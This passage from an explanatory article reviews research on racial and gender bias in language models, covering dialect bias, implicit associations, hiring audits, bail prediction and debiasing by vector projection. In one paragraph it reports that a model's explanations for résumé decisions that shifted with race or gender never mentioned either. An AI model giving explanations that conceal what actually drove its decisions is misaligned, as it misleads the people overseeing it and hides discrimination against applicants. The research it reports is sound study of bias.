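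The dialect experiment is some of the best evidence that bias can survive post-training. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. They rated the adjectives each model produced from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt used the dialect without naming the group, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models may differ in other ways too, but the result fits what Yahia and colleagues found about stereotypes that persist through post-training. A likely reason is that common sets of ratings contain no examples that reward a model for treating the two dialects equally.

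Hofmann and colleagues also say that the models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any researchers had recorded in people. This comparison is weaker, because the people described a named group, whereas the models described someone who wrote in a dialect. People might be harsher about a dialect than about a group. In one experiment the researchers cite, listeners thought a Black speaker with an alibi sounded more criminal and less trustworthy when he used the dialect.

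Later research suggests that dialect bias has not disappeared. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six newer models it tested gave standard English continuations a higher probability than dialect ones, even after text in the dialect. The models were less consistent when they chose between two continuations. After dialect text, Phi-4 picked standard English 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 picked the dialect 63.4% of the time. Preferring standard English is a milder fault than rating its speakers as more intelligent. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked models to rate the writers of tweets and found that the bias grew when a model was shown the dialect and standard English versions together.

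Models can also reproduce stereotypes when they label text, which matters if other models learn from those labels. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found this by having 19 models answer yes-or-no questions about short biographies that differed only in the person's name.

Word associations are another indirect test. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in 2025, adapted the Implicit Association Test for chatbots. The researchers gave a model two names, such as John and Sara, and asked it to assign one of them to each of several words, such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), most of the models passed direct tests of bias but still made racist and sexist associations. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025)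 found the same contrast in every model it tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest version of Llama 3.1.

It is less clear what these associations predict. A model that has to assign "kitchen" to John or Sara has little evidence except the stereotype, whereas a résumé contains plenty of better evidence. Psychologists have a similar dispute about implicit tests in people. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people's scores on these tests correlate only weakly with the attitudes they report, and that some researchers think the scores reflect regularities in people's surroundings more than personal prejudice. On that view, Bai's test would mainly measure regularities in the training text.

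### Models compared with people

A biased model might still be an improvement on the people it replaces. The classic evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City. Judges there had to decide whether to jail defendants before trial or release them, mainly by estimating who would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a model on the same kind of records and simulated its decisions. They estimated that it could have reduced crime, including failures to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could have done either while also reducing racial disparities.

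The simulation depends on knowing what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, which nobody observed. One way to check the simulation is to compare lenient and strict judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The model picks 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers compare the remaining 80, whose behaviour they know, with the strict judge's 80. The comparison is fair only if both judges see similar defendants.

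The result also depends on the chosen outcome being the right one and on courts following the model. A judge may reasonably care whether a defendant would lose a job or leave children without a parent, and judges in Kentucky used a similar program more in some counties than in others. Even so, the study shows that formal calculation can reduce a disparity that came from human judgement. However, Gao and colleagues cite research on American credit markets in which machine learning made predictions more accurate but increased racial disparities, because some groups gained more from the accuracy than others.

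The closest comparison for language models is with experiments on real employers. Gao and colleagues took their method from a study that sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. In that study, white applicants' callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher than similar Black applicants'. GPT-3.5's gap was slightly larger. Most later models had smaller gaps, which favoured Black applicants if they favoured either group.

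This comparison is encouraging for the newer models, but it is indirect, because the companies were handling applicants for real jobs while each model gave a one-word answer about a fictitious person. A gap of two percentage points is also relatively larger when callback rates are low. It is a fifth of a 10% rate but only a twenty-fifth of a 50% rate.

A small bias could do more harm in a hiring model than in a manager if many employers use the model. Someone who meets a prejudiced manager at one company can apply to another, but a shared model would have the same bias at both. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Nearly all of the 500 largest American companies use Workday's software.

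Most employers would probably have people check a model's recommendations. *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), a Brookings Institution article, describes an experiment on how well this works. More than 500 people selected candidates for 16 occupations. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which in some cases favoured candidates purely because of their race.

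| Recommendations | What participants chose |
|---|---|
| None | Mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time |
| In favour of white candidates for high-status jobs | Mostly white candidates 90.4% of the time |
| In favour of non-white candidates, against the stereotype | Mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time |

People followed the biased advice equally often whether it agreed with common stereotypes or contradicted them, so they were not just accepting what they already believed. Without advice, they showed almost no bias on average, though individuals may have leaned in opposite directions. The effect is much larger than the one Glickman and Sharot found for judgements of faces.

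The simulated AI was also far more biased than the models in most audits, and a bias of one or two points would presumably influence people less. But the experiment suggests that a human reviewer is a poor safeguard against a strongly biased model. A fair model might also make a prejudiced reviewer's decisions fairer.

### What has reduced the bias

The simplest remedy is to hide the names. When Rozado replaced them with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and gave each label to men and women equally often, the models chose both sexes at the same rate. Real résumés contain other clues to sex and race, though. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women more often wrote that they had "cared" or "volunteered" and men that they had "repaired" or "competed". Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés but added membership of a college's alumni group, and models still favoured applicants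 from historically Black colleges.

Employers can also tell a model not to discriminate, which nearly eliminated the bias in simple tests but often failed once the prompt described a real company. Asking the model to reason before answering had mixed results too. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, it removed the racial gap for three commercial models when Meta was the employer, but the gap came back when the prompt also restricted the selection to the top 10% of candidates. Rozado found no consistent advantage for reasoning models. *Could you be wrong* had more success with word associations by asking ChatGPT a follow-up question, whether it could be wrong. ChatGPT then pointed out the bias in its answer, but this method depends on the user thinking to ask.

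Reading a model's explanations doesn't reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. Explanations like these would not help the newspaper's moderator notice that a model treats some readers differently.

Karvonen and Marks got the most consistent results with a three-step method that changes the model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a vector, which contains information about race and gender that affects later decisions.

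1. Collect the vectors for texts about white people and for similar texts about Black people, and average each set. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* of length 1 that represents race.
2. Calculate how far along this direction each average lies, and take the midpoint, *b*.
3. Whenever the model processes a new text, replace each vector *v* with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

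where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction *u*. If the two averages lie at 3 and 1, *b* is 2, and the formula moves every vector to 2 along this direction without changing anything at right angles to it. The model can then no longer use that direction to tell Black applicants from white ones. The researchers did the same for gender, throughout the model.

In four open models, this procedure reduced gaps of up to about 11 points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1. It also worked for the résumés that mentioned a college, even though the researchers had found the directions using invented scenarios about other people. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in three models and by 3.7 in the fourth. Since the procedure is arithmetic, these results show that further calculation can remove at least some of the bias in a model's decisions.

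An employer who rents a commercial chatbot cannot use this method, because only the developer has access to the internal vectors. Someone also has to decide beforehand which groups to protect, and Karvonen and Marks tested the method only for bias between Black and white people and between men and women. It would not solve the newspaper's original problem either, because the filter hid the reader's comment without any information about who had written it.
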